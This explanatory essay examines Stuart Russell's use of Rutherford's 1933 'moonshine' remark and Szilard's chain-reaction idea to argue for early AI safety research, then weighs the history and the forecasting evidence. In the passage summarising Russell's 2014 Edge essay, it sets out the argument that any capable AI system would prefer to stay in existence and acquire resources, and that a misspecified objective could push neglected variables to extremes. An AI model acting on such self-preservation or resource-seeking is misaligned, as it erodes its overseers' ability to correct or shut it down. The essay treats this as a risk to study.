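# Stuart Russell's use of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark to argue for early work on AI safety

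## What Russell says and how his argument runs

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that cause further reactions. Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both depend on it. Since 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell has told this story to argue for early work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Leading specialists sometimes declare that human-level AI is impossible or very far off, and Russell argues that such dismissals, however confident, are no reason to delay that work.

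The experts Russell criticises are his colleagues in AI research. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and he wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant kind of mental task. In a statement written after he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) called AGI the long-standing goal of AI research; elsewhere he usually says "general-purpose AI". Superintelligent AI is AI far more capable than humans at making decisions in the real world. Russell does not expect a long interval between the two. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reasons that a system general enough to count as AGI would almost certainly already far exceed people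 in many areas because of computers' advantages in speed and memory. Value alignment, the goal he proposed for the field in 2014, means making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

### The Edge exchange

The 2014 version of the story appeared on Edge.org, a website that publishes essays by scientists and invites others to reply. The exchange began on 14 November with *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI might threaten human existence. Lanier objected to the "mythology" around the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. This mythology is a near-religious expectation that machines will surpass people and take over. Lanier argued that it produces cycles of overpromising and collapse, and that it hides the unpaid work of the people, such as translators, whose data the systems run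 on.

Lanier offered a thought experiment about physical danger in which somebody works out how to 3-D print cheap assassination drones. He argued that it makes little difference whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI program send them out, because the harm comes from the drone. He concluded that society should worry about controlling drones rather than the speculative algorithm.

Lanier also argued, much as Russell does, that progress in AI is hard to forecast. Accelerating towards a goal doesn't mean you will reach it soon if you don't know the terrain in between, and with AI, Lanier wrote, "We just have no idea." Lanier concluded that we should be modest about superintelligence, while Russell argues for precaution because it could be near as well as far off.

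John Brockman, who runs the site, asked for comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people are listed as having replied, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell. The background to the conversation was *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. Four days after Lanier's piece, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a rejoinder, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI complained that some participants had misunderstood the standard case for AI as an existential risk and had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

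### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", begins on 3 March 1939, when Szilard demonstrated a uranium fission reaction set off by neutrons. It opens with Szilard's memory of going home that night with very little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". Russell then goes back to September 1933, to Rutherford's speech and to Szilard having his idea the next day while crossing a road near Russell Square. He takes the date from the historian Richard Rhodes and quotes Rutherford as saying "the merest moonshine", which differs from the wording in his later book. How well the story fits the historical record is a separate question. Because the essay starts in 1939, readers already know how the physics turned out, and what Szilard felt about it, when they meet the man who said it would come to nothing.

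Russell is responding directly to Brooks, who by Russell's account had suggested that AI of this kind might be centuries away. Russell answers that a "miracle of understanding" (Myhrvold's phrase) can sometimes overturn an authoritative statement of impossibility within hours. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but Russell doesn't say how often it does.

Russell writes that the story doesn't show that AI will end the world, any more than it shows this for "gray goo" (imagined self-copying nanomachines) or "strangelets" (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). But he says no proof is needed, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility." This very low bar makes sense only because the possible loss is so large.

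Russell therefore needs a convincing argument that doesn't rest on the events of 1933, and he spends most of the essay giving one. He concedes that people have offered plenty of bad arguments, such as crude extrapolations of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. Like MIRI, he thinks many of the Edge contributors were answering those arguments and ignoring the better ones. His own concern is machines that make very good decisions, where "good" means that an action scores well on a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is, which a human designer has presumably specified. He sees two problems. The function may not match human values, which are hard to define. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, whatever its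 task, because both help it succeed.

Russell gives a mathematical reason why a small mismatch could matter a great deal. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* less than *n*, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. Nothing in the objective keeps those variables moderate, so the system will push one to its limit for even a slight gain on the variables that count. If people care about one of the variables the designer left out, the result may be terrible. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

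Russell asks the field to change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He does not ask for a halt, and he says nobody in the field is calling for regulation of basic research, which he thinks would be infeasible and, given the benefits of AI, misdirected. He compares value alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which researchers treat as part of the research itself. He concludes that if AI researchers come to see alignment the same way, the world need not be headed for grief.

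### The later tellings

Russell told the story again in *Defining Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with Edge. He said the official position in physics had been that nuclear energy could never be released, and "it went from never to sixteen hours". He immediately made his largest concession, that he did not expect AI to repeat this "because we need more than one breakthrough". He also pointed out that even in the nuclear case, another five or six years passed before anyone demonstrated a chain reaction.

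Russell keeps the analogy but bases the argument on the five or six years, which he calls "an incredibly short time". He says that if superintelligent AI were the same distance away, researchers would not have a solution to the control problem, his name for the problem of keeping power over machines more capable than their makers. In 2017, then, his argument depends on how the warning people get compares with the lead time, meaning the years of work needed to solve a safety problem. Five years of warning is not enough if the lead time is fifteen. This version of the argument doesn't require anything to happen overnight.

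In the 2017 telling, Russell also mentions that H. G. Wells had written about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and that Frederick Soddy, whom he describes as a famous physicist, understood the risk and urged people to think about it ahead of time. A careful listener in 1933 could therefore have found distinguished opinion on both sides. Russell objects to the establishment's choice of which opinion to treat as settled.

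Russell tells the story most fully in the first chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers. It comes directly after a section on recent progress, where he asks whether that progress means machines are about to overtake people. He answers "No", because several breakthroughs have to come first, and then uses the story to illustrate how hard breakthroughs are to predict. Szilard reads the *Times* at breakfast in his hotel, takes his walk, and the problem of releasing nuclear energy goes "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". The book adds that Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year and that the first patent for a nuclear weapon followed in France in 1939.

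Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when humanity's future is at stake. He accuses part of the AI community of a new denialism and compares it to a bus driver with all of humanity on board, who admits to driving as hard as he can towards a cliff but promises that the bus will run out of gas first. Unlike the Szilard story, which is about surprise, this comparison is about the absurdity of AI researchers working towards AGI while telling the public not to worry because they will fail.

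In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, Russell points to a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford. The report said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. To his knowledge, this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly taken such a view, and he complains that the report gave no argument for it. He compares it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

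In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, and told the story in the first of them. The Herald's radio review, which quotes the lecture at some length, includes a new detail. Rutherford makes the moonshine remark when someone asks him whether humanity might unlock the energy of the atom in the next thirty years. This makes the scene more like a modern interview about AI timelines. Russell draws the same moral as in the book, in almost the same words.

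### How far off Russell thought AGI was

Russell does not predict in any of these tellings that AGI is close. In *Human Compatible* he says he is not claiming that AI will necessarily succeed, and he thinks it "quite unlikely that it will happen in the next few years", but he calls it prudent to prepare. In the Reith Lecture, according to The Herald, he told the audience that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI" before he mentioned Rutherford.

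In an interview given after the book came out, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he lists what he thought was missing: real understanding of language, the ability of a system to manage its own thinking, learning that builds on what the system already knows, and planning over long time scales. Each would take a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea rather than more money, materials or engineering. He says such breakthroughs "can happen overnight", and gives Rutherford and Szilard as the example. This seems to contradict the 2017 interview, unless any single breakthrough can come overnight but the whole set cannot. Someone who read only the later interview would expect far more sudden progress than Russell had suggested two or more years earlier.

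The 2022 essay is the most careful statement of this position. Russell calls the missing breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable" and thinks it overly optimistic to suppose that more data and computing power will be enough. He quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Russell says this remains true. Accepting so wide a range amounts to declining to forecast, as one would expect from somebody who takes the moonshine story seriously. If the specialists of 1933 could not foresee a breakthrough one day away, a specialist in 2022 should not claim to know which decade the missing AI breakthroughs will come in.

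Those estimates all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. The 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible* added an afterword on developments since 2019 but left the Rutherford passage unchanged, including the words "quite unlikely". In December 2025 Russell gave a long interview to the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, which titled the episode with a warning that 2030 "might be the point of no return". *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Shortform's summary of the conversation, says he described AGI as a "quadrillion dollar magnet" because its estimated economic value of $15 quadrillion draws companies to put speed ahead of safety. He had reached a similar figure in the 2022 essay, where he calculated that using AGI to raise living standards everywhere to a respectable rich-country level would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today. The pressure he describes here is financial, which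 makes it different from the moonshine story, in which Szilard had an idea but almost no money.

### The argument in steps

Put together from all these versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. A leading expert dismissed a technology.
2. The key idea behind that technology came within a day.
3. So an expert dismissal cannot rule out a sudden breakthrough.
4. The stakes with AGI are very high, and preparation is slow.
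5. So safety work should not wait until experts agree that AGI is near.

Russell states the two historical claims every time he tells the story. The inference from them (step 3) is a mild paraphrase of two remarks that roughly make this point. He says in 2014 that the gap between "impossible" and possible may be hours, and in 2019 that betting against ingenuity is foolhardy.

Russell took longer to develop step 4. The 2014 essay covers the high stakes, warning that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity, but it doesn't discuss how long a solution would take. Russell first brings in slow preparation with his 2017 remark about five or six years. He is most direct in the 2019 article, where he says that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long it will take "to prepare and implement a solution" as well as on when the problem will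 arrive (his example is an asteroid heading for Earth). Step 5 follows from that principle. It appears in a gentler form in the line about prudence in *Human Compatible*, but the 2014 essay never states it in those words.

In this argument, the story of 1933 only removes the objection that "the experts tell us there is plenty of time". It gives no probability that AGI will come soon and no reason to think AGI would be dangerous. For the danger, Russell relies on the separate argument about utility functions. The conclusion also assumes that work done early will still be useful when AGI arrives. The 2014 essay gives another reason to start, which doesn't depend on the Szilard story. Russell writes that people will have to solve value alignment "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among humans. If he is right, the work is worth doing whether AGI is five years away or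 500.

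## What Rutherford said in 1933 and what Szilard worked out

The two historical claims in Russell's argument (steps 1 and 2) are roughly true. But Rutherford had a sound physical reason for what he said, and Szilard's idea left most of the problem unsolved.

### The wording of the remark

The remark survives in several versions. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the passage from *The Times* of 12 September 1933. Rutherford granted that a proton striking an atom might release far more energy than the proton carried, but warned that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called it a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and then made the remark about moonshine. He added that the subject was still scientifically interesting because it gave insight into atoms.

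Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* gives a slightly different wording with the same meaning, in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing". It credits this wording to *The Times* and also cites a *New York Herald Tribune* report headlined "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told".

In 2014 Russell quoted the phrase "the merest moonshine", which comes from the summary that *Nature* printed on 16 September. The sentence there is a reporter's paraphrase and leaves out "on the average" and "in this way". In *Human Compatible* Russell used the *Times* wording but quoted only the moonshine sentence. Readers of either version see a flat denial without the reason for it.

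But Rutherford's moonshine remark was about more than protons. It covers anyone looking for power in "the transformation of the atoms", by whatever method. Arthur Stewart Eve, a colleague who published a biography of Rutherford in 1939, recorded an even broader statement from the same meeting, that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". This prediction was wrong, and according to Eve, Rutherford had reminded his audience of a similar mistake in the same speech. Lord Kelvin, speaking in Leicester in 1907, had declared the atom indestructible, and physicists had since transmuted a great many atoms.

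Step 1 therefore holds. Rutherford argued against one method and dismissed the whole technology.

### Why a proton beam loses energy

The argument against that one method was correct. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working at Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. A lithium nucleus that absorbs a proton splits into two helium nuclei, also called alpha particles. Together these weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and proton, and the missing mass is released as energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes the result as the first direct experimental confirmation of Einstein's E = mc².

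The energy gain follows from the masses. By modern measurements, a lithium-7 atom and a hydrogen atom together weigh 8.0238 atomic mass units, and two helium atoms weigh 8.0052. The difference of 0.0186 units equals about 17.3 million electronvolts. An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains when accelerated through one volt. Rutherford wrote in 1933 that his laboratory could easily detect transmutation at only 60,000 or 70,000 volts. When a proton with 70,000 electronvolts transmutes a lithium atom, the reaction releases roughly 250 times the proton's energy.

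But nearly all the protons miss. A nucleus is only about a ten-thousandth as wide as its atom, and it repels protons because both are positively charged. A proton that misses loses its energy to the electrons in the target, which only heats the target. At 70,000 volts, the beam would break even only if at least one proton in 250 caused a reaction, and the real share was far lower. Firing more protons doesn't help, because the energy put in grows as fast as the energy that comes out.

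*Advent calendar #23* compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to fuel an engine, and calls Rutherford's statement "perfectly reasonable" in context. In *Ernest Rutherford* (2011), the physicist Douglas MacGregor agrees that the remark is true of a single reaction, but says it does not hold for a chain reaction.

### What neutrons change

James Chadwick, also at the Cavendish, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. Szilard saw that if some element split and gave off two neutrons when it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could keep the reaction going without a machine supplying a new particle for each hit.

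The size of a chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. One starting reaction causes *k* more, those cause *k*² more, so the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is less than 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *k*).

In Rutherford's lithium experiment *k* was practically zero, because the alpha particles that flew out hardly ever caused another reaction. At *k* = 0.9, one starting reaction leads to a total of about 10 before the process dies out. That multiplies the output by ten, which is still too little if almost all the beam's energy was wasted. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, as in a power reactor. At *k* = 2 the number of reactions doubles each round, and the 80th doubling gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴. With the earlier rounds included, the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram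 of uranium. If each round takes a ten-millionth of a second, a typical figure for fast neutrons, all 80 doublings take eight millionths of a second.

Even if a reaction releases two neutrons, *k* can be less than 2, because some neutrons escape through the surface and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, which is why Szilard's idea required a large mass. Much of the later work on reactors went into raising *k* from below 1 to just above it.

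Rutherford's sums were right, then, but they applied only to reactions that someone has to start one at a time.

### From the idea to the reactor

The evidence does not date Szilard's idea as exactly as Russell's "sixteen hours" suggests. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he read the *Times* report on 12 September and had the idea immediately. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks, in his hotel room and on long walks, and found the answer in early October. Jardine finds October more plausible, particularly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him from attending the lecture, but she admits that this is surmise. In a recollection recorded years later, Szilard could place the meeting itself only between August and October. The phrase "within a day" in step 2 should therefore be "within a day, or possibly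 a month". Russell's point about surprise still holds, because a few weeks would also be very fast.

Szilard didn't know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium. Published measurements made its nucleus look heavy enough to fall apart and release a neutron, but the figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. In a patent application of March 1934, part of which later became a secret patent, he mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements. But he didn't know that uranium could split in two, and some of his proposed reactions relied on clumps of neutrons that no one had observed.

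OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy's information office, notes that he was little known among nuclear physicists and found little support for a large research project. He kept looking for five years. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he ended the search in 1938 at Rochester, New York, where he was testing indium. He found that he could explain its odd behaviour without supposing that neutrons split it, and he gave up on the chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

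That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus breaks into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard about it in January from his friend Eugene Wigner and saw at once that the pieces should emit some neutrons, because they would have more than nuclei with their charge can hold.

On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn tested whether fission releases neutrons at Columbia University. They put radium inside a block of beryllium, and the radium's gamma rays knocked slow neutrons out of the beryllium and into a sample of uranium. Any neutrons from fission would have more energy than these slow ones, so they could tell the two apart. Once they had the equipment, they detected the fission neutrons in one afternoon.

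This was still not a chain reaction. In 2017 Russell put the interval between the idea and the first demonstration of one at five or six years, but that is how long it took to get to fission and the Columbia experiment. The demonstration took more than nine years. After the Columbia experiment, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson tried uranium in water, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium. They measured more neutrons coming out of the uranium than going into it and concluded that the arrangement would work. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them it wouldn't, because water also absorbs neutrons, and if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Szilard gave up on water and worked out in July 1939 that graphite looked much better. Ordinary graphite contained boron, which also absorbs neutrons, so he had to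 get manufacturers to make graphite without it.

Fermi's team, which included Szilard, started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States tested and used atomic bombs in the summer of 1945. The historian Barton Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, places Szilard's idea of a chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the reactor and twelve before the bomb.

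The claim that the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours" overstates what Szilard had achieved in 1933. He worked out the right condition in a day, or perhaps a few weeks, and nobody had to revise it. It turned a problem that looked hopeless into a search for an element that releases enough neutrons. But for the next five years no one knew whether such an element existed, and by the end of them Szilard, who understood the idea best, had concluded that he couldn't find one. The problem could reasonably, if somewhat generously, be called "essentially solved" in 1939, and the reactor came more than nine years after the idea.

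### Whether Rutherford meant it

All of this assumes that Rutherford believed what he said, but the historian of science John Jenkin argued in 2011 that he did not. In a passage that *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later negative statements about atomic energy were part of "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. On this reading, Rutherford knew there might be ways to release the energy, especially with neutrons, and played them down in public.

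There is decent evidence that Rutherford knew about the possibility and feared it. He had predicted the neutron a dozen years before Chadwick found it. According to Science News, he said during the First World War that a pound of radium held as much energy as 100 million pounds of coal, and that he was not eager for anyone to learn to release it faster while people still fought wars. By the 1930s he understood that a plentiful supply of neutrons would allow a rapid release. MacGregor reports that the physicist Jim Al-Khalili has found comments by Rutherford that support this view, and that Rutherford closely followed the work of Fermi and Niels Bohr.

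It is much harder to show that he misled people. Science News adds that Rutherford knew of no source that could supply neutrons in such quantities, and that he considered the prospects "not very promising", or words close to that. He could honestly have called the idea moonshine even if he thought it would be possible with such a source, because nobody had one. To settle the matter, we would need a private statement from around 1933 in which Rutherford rated the chances well above what he told the public, and the evidence here includes none. One reader of the blog post objected that scientists are too ambitious to suppress a huge discovery, but this objection is weak because Szilard tried to keep the fission results secret in 1939. The better reason to doubt that Rutherford misled people is that the physics of proton beams explains his remark without any hidden motive.

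If Jenkin is right, Rutherford is a bad example of an expert who failed to see what was coming. Russell's warning against relying on expert dismissals would still apply, but the reason would be that experts may have motives for saying less than they know.

Rutherford did not speak for all of physics, although Russell described the impossibility of atomic energy as the official position. Rutherford himself had taken atomic energy seriously thirty years earlier. In 1903 he and the chemist Frederick Soddy calculated that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year, far more than any chemical reaction could supply. The historian Helge Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, writes that the prospects of what they called "atomic energy" fascinated both men. They thought that all atoms contained it, not just radioactive ones, and that it might explain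 why the sun keeps shining. Soddy continued to take it seriously, as Russell acknowledges.

Szilard recalled that the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard then asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test the elements one by one. Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, another chemist, who thought the experiment ought to be done. In late 1945, after Hiroshima, Weizmann told Szilard that he had tried to find the money and couldn't.

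## Whether the story shows that AGI could arrive without warning

Step 3 of Russell's argument, that an expert dismissal cannot rule out a sudden breakthrough, needs only one supporting case, and Rutherford's is enough. But a listener could easily read too much into the story. It doesn't show that experts are often wrong when they dismiss a technology, because we would also have to count the dismissals that turned out right. We would need evidence about AI to conclude that AGI will come by a sudden breakthrough, as the idea of the chain reaction did.

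### How much a dismissal should reassure us

Suppose we think a technology has a 10% chance of being near, meaning less than ten years away, and then a leading expert dismisses it. How much we should lower that estimate depends on how often experts dismiss near technologies and how often they dismiss far-off ones. Suppose they dismiss 60% of the near ones and 95% of the far-off ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 are near, and experts dismiss 60 of them. The other 900 are far off, and experts dismiss 855. So 60 of the 915 dismissed technologies are near, or about 6.6%. Since the estimate falls only from 10% to 6.6%, the expert's dismissal should reassure us only a little.

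If experts dismissed only 5% of near technologies, the same sum would give 5 out of 860, or 0.6%, and a dismissal would be very reassuring. If they dismissed 95% of them, the chance would stay at 10%, because experts would be equally likely to dismiss a technology whether or not it was near. The 1933 story shows that experts sometimes dismiss near technologies, but not whether they dismiss 5% or 95% of them.

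Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a reason to think experts may well not see AGI coming in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that experts who say "fifty years" often just mean that they can't see how to do something, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He grants that such forecasts are sometimes right, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. He thinks Rutherford made a related mistake by judging the future by how laborious it was to split atoms with the tools of 1933.

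Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017). The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset answered the same question about every *task* and gave 44 years. The two numbers should be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. This is better evidence than the Rutherford story, since it comes from hundreds of experts and concerns AI. But it shows that their forecasts were unreliable, which means they could be too early as well as too late.

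### The dispute over the examples

Yudkowsky uses the Rutherford story, as does the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. Ord draws a lesson close to Russell's, that when eminent scientists confidently denounce a technology, we have reason to doubt the technology but not to "bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky and Ord also cite Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called the chain reaction a remote possibility and later ran the first reactor, and Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years and flew two years later.

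*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 forum post, replies to both of them. Its author agrees with their conclusion but thinks the examples are less clear than they seem, and takes most of the evidence for this from Ord's own footnotes.

One footnote says that Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard and spurred him to look for a way around it. The post argues that this makes the failed forecast less surprising, because the discovery wasn't about to happen anyway. Szilard's own account supports the idea that the remark provoked him. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) writes that he was strongly tempted to switch to biology in 1933. When he explains why he didn't, he brings up Rutherford's speech, which "set me pondering".

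A commenter replied to this objection that the link between Rutherford's dismissal and the discovery makes the case an even better example of how unpredictable technology is, because Rutherford could hardly have expected it. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly set off discoveries, experts would be most wrong where they were most confident. The post's author accepted much of this. The commenter seems right, at least for Russell's purposes, because anyone who relied on Rutherford in September 1933 would have been surprised by the discovery, whatever caused it.

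According to the post, if Rutherford was hiding what he knew, as Jenkin suggests, the case is a warning only about subjects where experts have a motive to play something down.

When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The post suggests that Fermi may not have made a mistake. About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, and we would need a fair sample of Fermi's other predictions to know whether this was the one in ten. A critic in the comments replied that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, nobody can tell from their public statements whether a technology is close. The critic added that Fermi's estimate shows how little of the necessary information he had only a few years before he built the reactor.

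*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is harder on Fermi. It reports that his first answer was "Nuts!" and asks what physical argument he had for it. Some of Fermi's defenders suggest he reasoned that the Earth would already have blown up if chain reactions were possible. The companion replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't.

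Fermi's ten percent was a reasonable guess, because Szilard and Zinn had not yet done their experiment and Szilard himself had only recently stopped doubting the chain reaction. But "nuts" and "remote" were bad ways to express ten percent, as Rabi found out when he asked for a number.

Wright's forecast is the weakest of these examples. The only evidence for it is a speech he gave in 1908, when he had good reason to make his success sound unlikely. Even if he remembered it correctly, he didn't publish the forecast and may just have been venting his frustration to his brother.

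The post's best objection is that the writers probably went looking for failed forecasts, or already knew some and mentioned the ones that suited them. As the post explains in a footnote, people who search this way would be about as likely to find four such cases whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. So the cases hardly help to estimate the figure that mattered in the worked example.

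Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, had a partial answer. If there have only ever been about 100 really important technologies, including aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% of them took nearly the whole world by surprise, however the examples were chosen. The share could be higher, since nobody has checked the other 98. The 2% figure also measures how often the world was surprised, which is not quite the same as how often experts were wrong.

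### Forecasts that came too early

Someone could also hand-pick cases to support the opposite lesson, and the history of AI has plenty. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, but those problems took decades.

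More recent examples appear in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve forecasts it tracks, and four of those had failed. The failures included the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The forecast that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is no more representative than the examples of Rutherford and Fermi.

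Early forecasts affect how much we should learn when experts do *not* dismiss a technology. In the worked example, experts fail to dismiss 40 of the 100 near technologies and 45 of the 900 far-off ones, so when they don't dismiss a technology, the chance that it is near rises from 10% to 47%. But if experts are more excitable and dismiss only 70% of far-off technologies, the chance rises only to 13%. Given AI's history, something closer to 13% might have been right for most of the past seventy years.

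### Whether AI resembles nuclear physics in 1933

Szilard needed one idea to see how a chain reaction could work, although he then needed someone to discover fission. Russell thinks AGI needs several breakthroughs, which makes a sudden arrival much less likely. As an illustration, assume each missing breakthrough has a 10% chance of coming in any given year, independently of the others. If only one is missing, there is a 10% chance that AGI becomes possible within a year. If four are missing, the chance that all of them come within a year is one in 10,000, but the chance that they all come within ten years is about 18%. So if several breakthroughs are missing, as Russell conceded in 2017, AGI is very unlikely to become possible as suddenly as the chain reaction seemed to on Szilard's walk, but it could plausibly arrive within a decade.

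There is no agreed list of what AI still needs to reach AGI. The history of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, suggests that big steps in AI may consist of smaller ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains that researchers had already seen the value of its main ingredient, attention, which lets a model pass information across long stretches of text. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. But he still says, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Fixing that might take one idea, several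 ideas, or just more of the same work.

The most careful attempt to find out how often technology jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by two a year and someone reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

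AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and ten events produced all of these larger jumps. AI Impacts chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 (32%) is an upper limit on the share of technology trends in general with jumps this large.

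In a study by AI Impacts, nuclear weapons produced one of the most extreme jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per unit of weight. Russell therefore chose a very unusual technology for his analogy. The study's two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. The image recognition trend included AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep learning boom. But AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with, and two trends are weak evidence about AI as a whole.

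*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump in their development. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent enormous sums on them. By the time physicists understood that they were possible, they were already well worth a huge effort. They also involved a threshold, the minimum mass for a chain reaction.

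Thresholds can turn gradual progress into a sudden result. Planes got steadily faster after 1903, but this didn't speed up transatlantic crossings until planes could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. They reached that range in 1919, and the record speed for a crossing rose about fourfold. Fermi's reactor had the same kind of threshold, at *k* = 1. In AI, the most debated threshold is the point where systems can do AI research without human help.

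Yet a sudden result can still be predictable. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets before 1957 could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would be much faster than planes as soon as they had the range. Such predictions depend on seeing the trends, which secrecy can hide. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned about the bomb only when he became president. The 2020 forum post argued that AI was much more open and therefore a poor match for the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo replied that the comparison depends on how open AI research will be when the most dramatic advances begin, and that OpenAI had already started to become less open.

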